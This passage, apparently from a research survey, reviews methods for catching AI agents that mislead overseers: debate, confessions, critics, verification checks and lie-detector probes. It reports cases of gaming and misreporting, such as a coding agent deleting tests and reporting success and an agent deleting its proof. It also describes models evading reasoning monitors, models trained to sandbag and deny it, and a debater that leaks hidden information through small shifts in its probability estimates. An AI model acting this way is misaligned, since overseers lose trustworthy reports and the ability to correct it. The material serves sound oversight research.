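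The opponent has to challenge the report's conclusion as well as its individual statements. If the rules reward it only for finding false statements, it loses to a report that is entirely true. The manager could instead ask it for one fact that would change the decision, along with evidence for that fact. It would then gain nothing by pointing out a trivial omission, such as the colour of a button.

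A model can also describe a picture accurately while leaving out the part that matters. *Debate with Images* (2025) had models debate whether another model's response to a picture was deceptive, and required them to support their claims with evidence from the picture. With GPT-4o, this made verdicts about 1.25 times as accurate. The benchmark included other kinds of deception besides deliberate omissions, so the gain doesn't show how well the method detects omissions in particular.

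This approach fails when the opponent misses the fact too, as honest debaters sometimes did in the debates about stories. The opponent also needs its own access to the record. If the agent chooses which log entries to pass on, the opponent can argue only about those entries.

### Asking for a separate account

The agent often has the information that its answer leaves out. In Zhang's example, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a test. The user could have learned this by reading the reasoning or by getting the agent to repeat it.

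Developers can't count on the reasoning to stay this informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote there. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried asking for the information directly in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After the model answers as usual, they ask it for a confession, a separate account of whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. During training, a grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and this doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it. The researchers expect this to work as long as telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the confession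 reward.

Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answers with confessions of any misconduct, and tested it in situations designed to provoke misconduct. It often admitted to lies and omissions in its original answers, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. On average, it misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those where it did nothing wrong, so it isn't the share of misconduct that went unconfessed. For example, if a model misbehaved in 20% of cases, 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess 22% of its misconduct.

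After every job, the manager could ask the coding agent, "Which instructions did you not follow, and what did you remove, skip or fail to open?" The agent may admit that it deleted 12 tests. If it denies this, the manager has a specific statement to check, which the original report didn't provide.

The method depends on keeping the two rewards separate. Suppose the manager rejects every change whose confession mentions a problem, and the developer later trains the agent on the manager's approvals. The agent would then lose approval by confessing, and it could learn to leave problems out of both accounts. The developer would need to keep decisions based on confessions out of the training data.

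A confession also can't include what the agent doesn't know. If the agent misread the log and believes every test passed, it will honestly repeat the mistake. An agent that never thought to try an empty input will not confess to leaving that test out.

### When the critic and the record have the same gap

Many of these methods use a copy of the agent as the critic or opponent. A copy probably won't know anything the agent doesn't. If the agent has never learned that deleting a certain test is dangerous, its copy may read the entry for that deletion without flagging it.

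Adding more copies of the critic won't fix this. Suppose a critic misses one omission in five. If a second critic's misses were independent, both would miss only one in 25, but if it misses exactly the same omissions, the pair still misses one in five. A model from another developer might do better, though it may have learned from much of the same text. An engineer who knows the software may help more by adding two questions to the list than another copy of the critic would by rereading the log.

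To see whether two critics overlap in this way, the engineer can remove an important fact from each of several complete reports and record which omissions each critic finds. If the second critic finds only omissions that the first also found, it adds work without improving the check. The engineer should remove different kinds of facts, because a critic that always detects a missing test result may never detect a missing alternative.

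Even a better critic can't find an omission if the only record of what was left out is gone. In one run of Kezin's experiment, the agent deleted the only copy of its mathematical proof, read the routine files and reported only the ordinary findings. The report matched the remaining files, so an opponent would have had no evidence against it, and a list asking for "all verified results" would not have exposed the omission.

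To protect itself, the organization could have a separate system save the agent's files and actions as it works, somewhere the agent can't change them. The organization could then compare the files from before and after each job and ask about any that were missing. The comparison would show that the agent had deleted a file, and somebody could read the saved copy. They would still need a mathematician, or a model that would explain it, to understand why the proof mattered.

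## Judging answers that mislead with true statements

When the agent reports, "Every core test passes, and the change is ready for review," it leaves out the 12 failures. Suppose it adds, "Of the 60 tests, 48 passed, and the 12 that failed are outside the core group." A critic looking for missing results would then have nothing to add, but a busy manager may still approve the change because the good news comes first.

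The agent could have presented the same facts differently: "12 of the 60 tests failed, all outside the core group. The change still needs a review." If R and R′ are two reports containing the same facts, and D is the manager's decision, then presentation has affected the decision when

D(R) ≠ D(R′).

No sentence is missing here, so adding one would not fix the problem. The comparison also doesn't show which decision is right. To judge that, someone has to know whether the 12 failures matter.

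### Conclusions that no statement supports

Readers often have to work out for themselves how true statements are connected. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested how well 14 language models do this. Each model read posts about a real news event. The posts were consistent with the source records, but the researchers had selected and arranged them to suggest a rumour that none of them established. The model wrote its own interpretation of the posts and then judged whether they supported the rumour. Across 1,090 rumours, 12 of the 14 models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time.

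Posts about a siege at a café in Sydney included a count of 13 people alongside reports about hostages. A model concluded that there were 13 hostages, although the posts didn't establish that everyone counted was a hostage. A manager makes a similar leap by concluding from "every core test passes" that the change is safe to release.

Adding reviewers did not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues tried a majority vote among five runs of a model, and separately had another model review the posts along with the five runs' reports. Both methods still accepted more than half of the rumours. All five runs had read the same posts, so their agreement added no independent evidence. Carro and colleagues likewise found that neither voting nor discussion reliably improved the accuracy of groups of model judges in debates. Hu and colleagues tested models that are small or old by current standards, so newer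 ones may accept fewer rumours.

Hu and colleagues also tried a defence that used a separate model to check whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. For example, posts about delayed flights and crowded terminals make it plausible that an airport has closed, but only something like an official closure notice would establish it. When the posts strongly suggested a claim but none established it, the reader received a warning. The reader could also answer "uncertain". Together, these changes raised accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

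The gain is less impressive than it looks. The test had 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as a correct response to a rumour, so a reader who never accepted any claim would have been right 66% of the time. The best accuracy with the warning was 77%. In the main version of the test, the check found direct support for only 39% of the true claims. It also could not combine posts, such as two altitude readings that may show a rapid descent only when read together. A manager who asks "which sentence establishes that this change is safe to release?" would notice the leap in the agent's report, but would also delay some sound conclusions that rest on several facts.

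### Changing how one side argues

In a debate, an opponent can point out such leaps. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested whether presentation still affects people's verdicts there. Two models argued about who was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. One accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and the rules forbade both from inventing facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four styles:

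- Anchoring changed where information appeared, because people tend to stick with what they hear first.
- Verbosity made the argument longer and added another supporting reason.
- Jargon used technical or legal-sounding language.
- Fallacy used flawed reasoning, such as presenting two options as the only ones.

Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for choosing the right suspect. On average, the altered style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, so the study does not show which styles worked. The researchers altered the honest side's style as often as the dishonest side's, so a debater that learned these styles could win more often without being right more often.

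The size of the effect partly reflects how the researchers chose the debates. They kept an altered debate only if at least one of six model judges moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Ordinary differences in style would probably matter less. Training a debater to persuade a model judge might select for similar arguments, but the researchers told their debaters which styles to use and did not train them. The styles also changed more than wording, since an extra reason adds content and a fallacy is a bad argument even when every fact in it is true.

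Speaking order may have mattered more than style. Participants were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories always used the same order, so differences between the stories may explain some of the gap. Developers can guard against an order effect by showing each debate to some judges in one order and to others in the reverse.

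Only 30% of participants correctly identified the altered side, and those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Those who focused on physical evidence may simply have read more carefully, and the study did not test whether directing people to it would help.

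### Judges that see both sides and choose one

A judge can also cherry-pick when nobody is trying to mislead it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave model judges factual claims with evidence that people had collected. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient or was conflicting. The main test used 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models read all the evidence and answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 96%.

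The panel gave a one-sided verdict on 18.7% of the conflicting claims. For four newer models judging individually, the rate ranged from 21.3% (Mistral Small 4) to 48.0% (gpt-oss-120b). The prompt included a detailed description of the "conflicting" label, three examples and an instruction not to reduce mixed evidence to "refutes". When Xu replaced these with a brief description of each label, the newer judges' rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

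Some judges gave one-sided verdicts even after writing down the evidence for the other side. In one version of the test, the judge listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave its verdict with the list still available. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts, and for 18 of them its own list included opposing evidence. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same was true of 23 out of 33. So even if a model judge's notes include both the 48 passes and the 12 failures, the manager can't assume that its verdict reflects both.

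Xu tried several ways to reduce the problem:

| Change | One-sided verdicts on conflicting claims | Effect on claims whose evidence pointed one way |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions instead of brief labels, four newer judges | Fell from 59–64% to 21–48% | Judges wrongly answered "conflicting" less often |
| Listing the evidence before the verdict, four newer judges | Fell by 8 to 11 points for three judges; no reliable change for Mistral Small 4 | GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly answered "conflicting" 20% of the time, up from 9% |
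| Panel answers "conflicting" if any member does | Fell from 18.7% to 10.0% | Correct verdicts fell from 78% to 67% |
| Panel withholds one-sided verdicts below 90% confidence | Fell from 18.7% to 10.7% | Correct verdicts fell from 78% to 65% |

Clear instructions are the best first step, since they had the largest effect and did not make judges overuse the "conflicting" label. Listing the evidence is less dependable because much of GPT-5.6 Terra's improvement came from using the "conflicting" label more often for everything.

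All these rates depend on the dataset's labels, which may be unreliable. Two people independently reviewed 20 of the claims. One found three that were truly conflicting, and the other found two different ones. Some of the one-sided verdicts may therefore be reasonable. The judges also took a side on some claims with insufficient evidence, often at similar rates, so they may tend to avoid any non-committal answer.

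### Choosing among arguments that would all win

Even a debater that argues honestly for the right answer could use the debate for a second purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this possibility with a mathematical model. It reports no experiments and no observed cases of an AI system behaving this way.

In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and any of several sets of evidence would be enough. The debater also tries to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it picks evidence that hints at this. It wins with accurate evidence, and an examiner who checked only the verdict would find nothing wrong.

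The debater's overall goal is

U = Φ + λΨ.

Φ measures success at the stated task, which here is winning the debate. Ψ measures success at the second purpose, and λ is the weight the debater gives that purpose. If several arguments are equally likely to win, Φ is the same for all of them, so Ψ determines which one the debater uses, even if λ is very small.

In their proof, Holland and colleagues define Ψ as the amount of information that the debate reveals about a hidden fact, such as whether poor maintenance caused the damage. They use the doubly-efficient debate protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. At each step of a long calculation, one debater states the probability that the next binary digit is 1, and the protocol sets the digit to 1 with that probability. The opponent can challenge a probability that looks wrong, but the judge has to allow small errors because honest estimates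 are never exact. The debater can use this allowance to shift every probability slightly up if the hidden fact is true and slightly down if it is false.

Holland and colleagues prove that small shifts leave the chance of winning almost unchanged, while the information revealed about the hidden fact grows with the number of rounds until little uncertainty remains. Suppose the true probability is 50% at every step, and the debater reports either 51% or 49%. Someone who checks whether there are more 1s or 0s would identify the hidden fact about 58% of the time after 100 rounds and 98% after 10,000.

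The proof shows that a shift barely hurts the debater's chances if it is much smaller than this, about 0.04 percentage points or less. With shifts of that size, reaching 98% would take nearly six million rounds by the same calculation. This strategy would matter in very long automated debates, but hardly in a three-round debate that a person reads.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over a window of recent rounds. Unlike honest errors, which tend to cancel out, a steady shift in one direction remains in the average. They prove that a debater whose steady shift is above a certain size wins at most 1 time in 150, while one that doesn't shift its numbers wins at least 3 times in 5. A longer window catches smaller shifts but gives the judge more to check. The remedy doesn't stop shifts below that size, or shifts that change direction and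 cancel out within the window. It also can't stop a debater from choosing between two accurate pieces of evidence, as in the bridge example.

The proof also concerns information, whereas misleading someone means giving them a false belief. A judge who learns from the debate that the bridge was poorly maintained may have learned something true. Holland and colleagues mention distorted beliefs only as another way of defining Ψ. They show that a correct verdict does not rule out a second purpose, but they do not show that an honest debater can make a judge believe something false.

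### What an opponent can add

An opponent can challenge a statement as misleading even if it is true. Rahman and colleagues told their debaters to look for the biggest flaws in each other's arguments, and debaters lost points under the judging criteria for misrepresenting evidence. An opponent responding to the coding agent's report might point out that the 12 failed tests cover payments, which customers make every day. That would correct the impression that tests outside the core group hardly matter.

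This reply is strongest when a misleading impression depends on context that the opponent knows. Carro and colleagues found gains for human judges, but these are only indirect evidence for the reply, because their debates tested mistaken prior beliefs rather than misleading presentation of true facts.

The detective debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* come closer. Both debaters had access to the same story, and style still influenced the verdicts. But the researchers rewrote only one debater's speeches, so the opponent never responded to the altered version. An opponent who saw it could have explained the jargon or pointed out the fallacy. Nobody has measured how much of the 8.6-point shift such replies would remove, and an opponent could use the same styles itself. More context would not have helped the judges in Xu's test who had already listed the evidence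 on both sides.

### Accepting only what passes a check

Zhang and colleagues propose taking persuasion out of the decision. In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the discussion, the organizer lists every requirement, for example that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. In each round, the organizer picks one requirement at random, checks it against fixed records, and rejects the schedule if the check fails. The model may explain its schedule, but its explanations don't count towards acceptance.

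A claim's evidence score starts at 1. Each check the claim passes multiplies the score by 1/q, where q is an upper limit on a false claim's chance of passing. The organizer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of approving a false claim. Zhang and colleagues prove that the actual chance stays within δ whatever the model outputs, provided q is correct and allows for the organizer's own mistakes.

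This protection can take many checks. If one of 60 tests failed, a random draw would miss it 59 times in 60. Even a manager who made no mistakes would need 179 passed checks to reduce the chance of a false acceptance to 5%. Reading all 60 results would be quicker. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with 100 requirements and a person who checks correctly 90% of the time, acceptance takes more than 300 passed checks.

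The method is practical when each check is likely to expose an error. For example, a standard random test for the multiplication of two matrices (tables of numbers) catches a wrong result at least half the time. If the person makes no mistakes, five passed tests are enough, because a wrong result would pass all five at most about 3% of the time (0.5^5).

The guarantee covers only the claim the person checks. "Every core test passes" is true, so no correct check would refute it, but the manager could still wrongly conclude that the change is safe to release. The manager has to turn "safe to release" into a complete list of requirements, including any about tests outside the core group. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a formal claim may not match the original wording, and they exclude questions without a definite answer.

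Presentation can also affect the checks. The manager might ask for the result of test 41 and receive an accurate 2,000-line log with the result buried in the middle. Human error has to stay within the limit even for answers like this, and Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether it can.

In tests where one model judged another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of them. When Sonnet was also told that its judge was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 9.1%. On a harder exam where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 32% of its wrong initial answers without a change, compared with 25% of its right ones. Haiku chose its own questions and followed no fixed checks or acceptance threshold, so these results do not test the guarantee. They are a reason not to rely on a model judge's approval when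 the judge can decide what counts as convincing.

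## Testing whether the model believes what it says

If an agent reports that all 60 tests passed and a manager sees in the log that test 41 failed, the manager knows the report is false, but not whether the agent misread the log or lied. A lie detector is meant to distinguish the two by checking for signs that the agent believed something other than what it wrote.

### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector is another model that reads the transcript and judges whether the agent lied. Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used GPT-5.5 Pro for this when they compared four detectors. It read the conversation and the model's written reasoning, but not the system prompt (the developer's opening instructions), which might have contained an order to lie. It rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted 8 or more as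 a lie. This monitor can easily detect the lie if the coding agent's reasoning includes "12 tests failed, but I'll report success", but it has much less evidence if the reasoning never mentions the failures.

Another option is to ask the model, "Did you lie in your last message?" An honest model says no, but so does a model that lied and denies it. Cooney and colleagues therefore built a detector, the Did-You-Lie probe, that uses the model's internal activity as it answers yes or no. To train it, they asked models which country a famous city is in, with instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Because the training data includes lying models that answer "no", the probe can't rely on the answer alone.

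A probe can also read internal activity while the model makes the original statement. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. In the simplest version, the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. If hᵢ is the list for token i, w the weights and b a constant, a reply of n tokens scores

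score = (1/n) × Σ (w · hᵢ + b).

Researchers find the weights by showing the model the same factual sentences after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to deceive, and training the probe to tell the two cases apart. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research developed this version in 2025, and Cooney and colleagues call it the Apollo probe.

The last detector, which Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses only the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers and needs no access to its internal activity. After the model makes a statement, the researchers ask it 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. For each, they record how much more likely the model is to answer yes than no. A classifier then learns which patterns in these 50 numbers tend to follow a lie.

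Every detector except the monitor has to learn from examples, and Cooney and colleagues trained these separately for each model. They counted a reply as a lie if its score passed a threshold, which they set so that each detector flagged 1% of a model's replies to ordinary requests. Small errors in the threshold can greatly change how many lies a detector catches. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

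### How researchers decide that an answer is a lie

To train or test a detector, researchers need answers that they already know to be lies. The usual method comes from Ren and colleagues, who built the MASK benchmark. Applied to the coding agent, it would work like this:

1. In a neutral conversation, show the agent the test log and ask whether any tests failed. Ask three times, then ask two related questions whose answers should agree.
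2. In a separate conversation, show it the same log, add a reason to lie, such as a bonus for the team if the change goes out today, and ask for a report.
3. Have another model work out which answer each reply commits to. A vague reply such as "some people report problems" commits to neither.
4. Compare the answers with a program. If the agent said in neutral conditions that tests failed and said under pressure that none did, label the report a lie.

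Evasive reports don't count as lies, and neither do reports from a model whose neutral answers disagree with each other. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that might change the model's mind, such as ones announcing "new evidence", because a model that believes the evidence isn't lying when it repeats the claim.

To check the method, they labeled 150 examples by hand, and these labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of cases. These figures are good enough for comparing how often different models lie, but they leave a lot of doubt about any single answer. The labels also cover only explicit falsehoods, so a detector that does well on them may still miss a misleading statement such as "48 tests passed".

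Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, also had GPT-5 review the candidate lies with full information about each case, which changed about 25% of the labels. Many of the changes involved models that had apparently switched answers to agree with a user. A hint about the user's opinion sometimes changes a model's answer at random, in either direction, and a simple comparison counts every change towards the user's view as a lie. The revised labels are still uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the kind of lie, and the annotator checked at most ten examples of each kind.

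With labels this noisy, even a perfect detector would seem to make mistakes.

### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Cooney and colleagues first tested the four detectors on models instructed to lie. They used trivia questions that each model answered correctly when asked neutrally. The model then answered once with a prompt encouraging honesty and once with a prompt encouraging a lie. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. The test included about 5,000 answers and 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and inspect their internal activity.

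All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is encouraging, because people worry most about lies from capable models. But the models were only following instructions to answer trivia questions incorrectly, and the researchers hadn't asked them to hide anything in their reasoning from a monitor.

For a harder test, the researchers trained 13 models to hide something. One kind acts on a belief that the user is female but denies having any information about the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English and denies doing so. Others invent academic citations or quietly promote themselves over rival models. The detectors had to flag the denials without flagging honest answers to similar questions. For example, they had to flag the first kind of model when it said "I don't know your gender",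 but not when it truthfully said "I don't know your hair colour".

Balanced accuracy gives lies and honest answers equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2.

Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives median results for the detectors that don't read the model's reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies on instruction | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, lies on instruction | AUROC, trained lies |
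|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The monitor that read the written reasoning scored far better on the trained lies, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had built these models so that their reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

On trained lies, the Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning that it ranked a random lie above a random honest answer three times in four, but its classifications were barely better than guessing. The threshold for flagging an answer as a lie is probably much of the problem, because AUROC doesn't depend on it. A detector that flagged 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it ranked them well. Researchers could choose a better threshold if they had labelled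 examples of the model's lies, but a manager who has never caught the agent lying has none to use.

To find out why the scores fell, the researchers gave untrained models the instructions behind the gender behaviour and tested the detectors again. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so they seem unable to detect this sort of lie at all. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so it could recognize the behaviour when it came from a prompt, but it lost most of that ability when the behaviour came from training. This matters for real systems because a developer can read a system prompt that tells a model to lie, but can't directly read what the model learned in training.

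### What a detector learns from its examples

Hopkins and colleagues tested whether detectors failed because they had learned from artificial lies, such as false sentences written for the model by researchers. They used 12 settings that led models to lie in their own words, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples of honest and dishonest answers. In one setting, a chess program was told it would be shut down if its rating went above 1,200, and then chose a worse move than it could have. In another, a model picked a wrong answer because it was marked with a star, then justified the choice without mentioning the star.

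They then trained models from the Gemma 3 family to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than the same models scored without the training. Neither more training nor a wider mix of lies closed the gap.

A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability did also work on the deliberately bad chess moves, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted whether a detector would transfer better than their categories of lies did. A detector trained on agents that misreport test results might therefore learn to recognize overconfident test reports, and miss the same agents lying about a deleted file.

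Probes have a similar weakness. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. For each question, the model gave a true answer as an ordinary assistant and a false one in character.

Most of the probes seemed to work, but they could have succeeded by recognizing the prompt, because every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true answer followed the assistant's. The researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt and scored them again. For example, a flat-earther's prompt preceded both "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round".

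They also tested whether probes confuse honesty with obedience. In one example, the model has to work out 7 + 6 and write the answer in square brackets. The probe then scores two replies, "(13)" and "[11]". The first is true but breaks the formatting rule, and the second is false but follows it. These are the AUROC scores for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Obedience test |
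|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, like the Apollo probe | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A probe that scores well below 0.5 does worse than guessing, because it consistently ranks true answers as more likely to be lies than false ones. Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the obedience test. The eighth scored 0.956, but it scored near the bottom on the character answers and ranked truth exactly backwards on a test of whether probes follow a character's private beliefs.

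Suppose a company tells its coding agent to write upbeat status reports, and 12 of 60 tests fail. Reporting "All 60 tests passed" would follow the instruction, while reporting "12 tests failed" would not. A probe that tracks obedience would miss the lie and flag the honest report.

The new probe is also a simple classifier, and the main change is in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, and labelled each reply by whether it was true. The obedient reply in these examples is always false, so the probe can't learn to treat obedience as honesty. Its perfect score on the obedience test is expected, because the researchers designed the training to remove that confusion. It also scored at least 0.900 on both versions of the character test for all three models, which is better evidence because the training data contained no such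 role-play.

That doesn't make it a reliable lie detector yet. The experiments used single questions and models of at most 70 billion parameters, and didn't include lies that came from training. There may also be other confusions that nobody has found. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe passed the obedience test and two similar tests almost perfectly, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

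### Asking a model about its own answers

Before training their detectors, Hopkins and colleagues asked models whether a transcript contained a lie. Small models did little better than guessing. Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, well above the trained detectors' results on unfamiliar lies.

The comparison isn't quite fair to training, because the trained models had at most 27 billion parameters. Training the larger model gave no clear result, since it had almost no room to improve. The task may also have been easier than catching a lie in practice. Most of the prompts included the system prompt as well as the conversation, and in some settings the system prompt contained an instruction to lie. GPT-5 also made the final labels by reading the same transcripts, so another capable reader was likely to agree with it. Even so, a manager choosing between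 a strong general model and a small specialized detector should probably try the general model first.

Models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a part may avoid breaking character, and that asking about a third party gets around this. The manager could copy the agent's report into a new conversation and ask the same model to assess it as someone else's work.

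*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found much the same with models that nobody had trained for a lie-detection experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor some political subjects. Qwen3 models often refuse to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, or say something false, but they occasionally answer correctly. The researchers used 90 such questions and more than 1,500 relevant facts to test whether two Qwen3 models could recognize their own false answers.

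When an answer appeared to come from another model, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking classified it almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these subjects. Asking them directly about their own last response worked less well. Qwen3-32B flagged more of its truthful answers, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reported inaccuracies more often after true answers than after false ones. Probes did almost as well as questions about another model's supposed answer for the smaller model and somewhat worse for the larger one, and they require much less computation.

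These results are encouraging because the false answers came from commercial training, which is closer to the situation supervisors face. But Casademunt and colleagues left out answers on which their accuracy measures disagreed, so the detectors were tested only on the clearer cases. They also labelled answers as truthful or untruthful without establishing what the model believed each time. There is good evidence that the models know more than they usually state. After training on general examples of honesty that didn't mention the censored subjects, the smaller model stated 73% of the facts correctly over ten attempts per question, up from 26%. But a model can know a fact and still produce a false sentence about it out of habit.

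### The objection that nobody can label the examples

Smith and colleagues argue that habits like this are a problem for the whole field. They want detectors for strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief, but they say researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest. If the labels are wrong, a detector may score well only because it has learned the same mistake.

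One difficulty is telling deliberate deception from a learned habit. In one example, a model summarized loan applications for a second model, which made the decision. Training rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities and penalized it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. The summaries would look the same whether it was hiding its bias from the monitor or had only learned to write harshly about some people.

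Role-play also makes the labels doubtful. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and has the President ask whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and added stage directions, including snapping to attention and locking eyes with the President. This would count as a lie in MASK. Smith and colleagues think Gemini was writing fiction, and an author who invents a lying character isn't lying to the reader. Gemini also tended to guess that such prompts came from AI researchers.

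A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they had great difficulty getting Gemini to say otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect disappeared. Telling Gemini that it was Qwen seems to have changed its belief about itself, so "I am Qwen" was closer to an honest mistake than a lie. The MASK method would mislabel a case like this because it assumes that a belief measured in one conversation still holds in another.

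Detecting lies, unlike detecting strategic deception, doesn't require establishing the model's purpose, but it still requires knowing what the model believed when it spoke. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a part, because the user reads the same false claim either way. This makes labelling much easier, but the detector then measures departures from the assistant's usual answer, which include fiction.

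Smith and colleagues also consider labeling responses as honest or deceptive based on the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, that is strong evidence of deception. But this method would label a lie as honest if the model never mentioned it in its reasoning, and supervisors most need a detector for those lies.

### How far models with verified beliefs answer it

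Cooney and colleagues built their 13 models with these objections in mind. In seven existing families of models trained to deceive, they had found little evidence that most believed the opposite of what they said. To make their own, they gave a model a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour, collected its replies, and removed any whose reasoning didn't clearly show the belief. They then trained the model on the remaining replies without the prompt.

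One model that believed the user was female had to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French. French adjectives change with the speaker's gender, and the model chose the feminine *contente*, noting in its reasoning that the user was female. When the user asked directly what their gender was, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the answer but should deny it, then replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

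This is a strong answer to the objection about changed beliefs. The belief and the denial appear in the same reply, so nobody has to assume that the belief carried over from another conversation.

It answers the objection about reflexes less completely. The training examples included reasoning, so a model could have learned to write "the user is female" as mechanically as it learned to write the denial. The researchers tested two of the behaviours in situations the training hadn't covered. The gender models acted on their belief in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B. An earlier model, which other researchers trained to believe the user was male, did so in 49%. The models that hide their mathematical ability reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions, including a puzzle disguised as a job interview. A reflex would be unlikely to generalise this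 far. Rates below 100% are expected, since a model could answer many of these questions acceptably without using the belief. The researchers did not report the same test for the other behaviours, such as inventing citations.

We learn much less about strategic deception from these models. They deny their behaviour because the researchers trained them to, and nothing suggests that they aim to give the user a false belief. Cooney and colleagues' definition of lying doesn't require an intent to deceive, so these denials are lies under it. Smith and colleagues could accept that and still say that the models don't show the strategic deception they are worried about. The role-play objection also partly applies, because the models were trained to imitate replies that a system prompt had produced, and the researchers think the trained models probably still resemble models following a prompt.

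Verification is also circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only verify lies that leave evidence. In this study, that evidence was in the model's written reasoning. The tests therefore exclude lies that leave no trace there, so the monitor's score of 0.82 is a poor guide to how well it would detect such lies.

The poor results are easier to trust than the good one, because the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions failed on lies that another model could often spot by reading the reasoning. Some labels may be wrong, and all 13 models were built on two closely related ones, so the scores could be very different in another test. But a method that scores 0.50 here needs more work before anyone relies on it.

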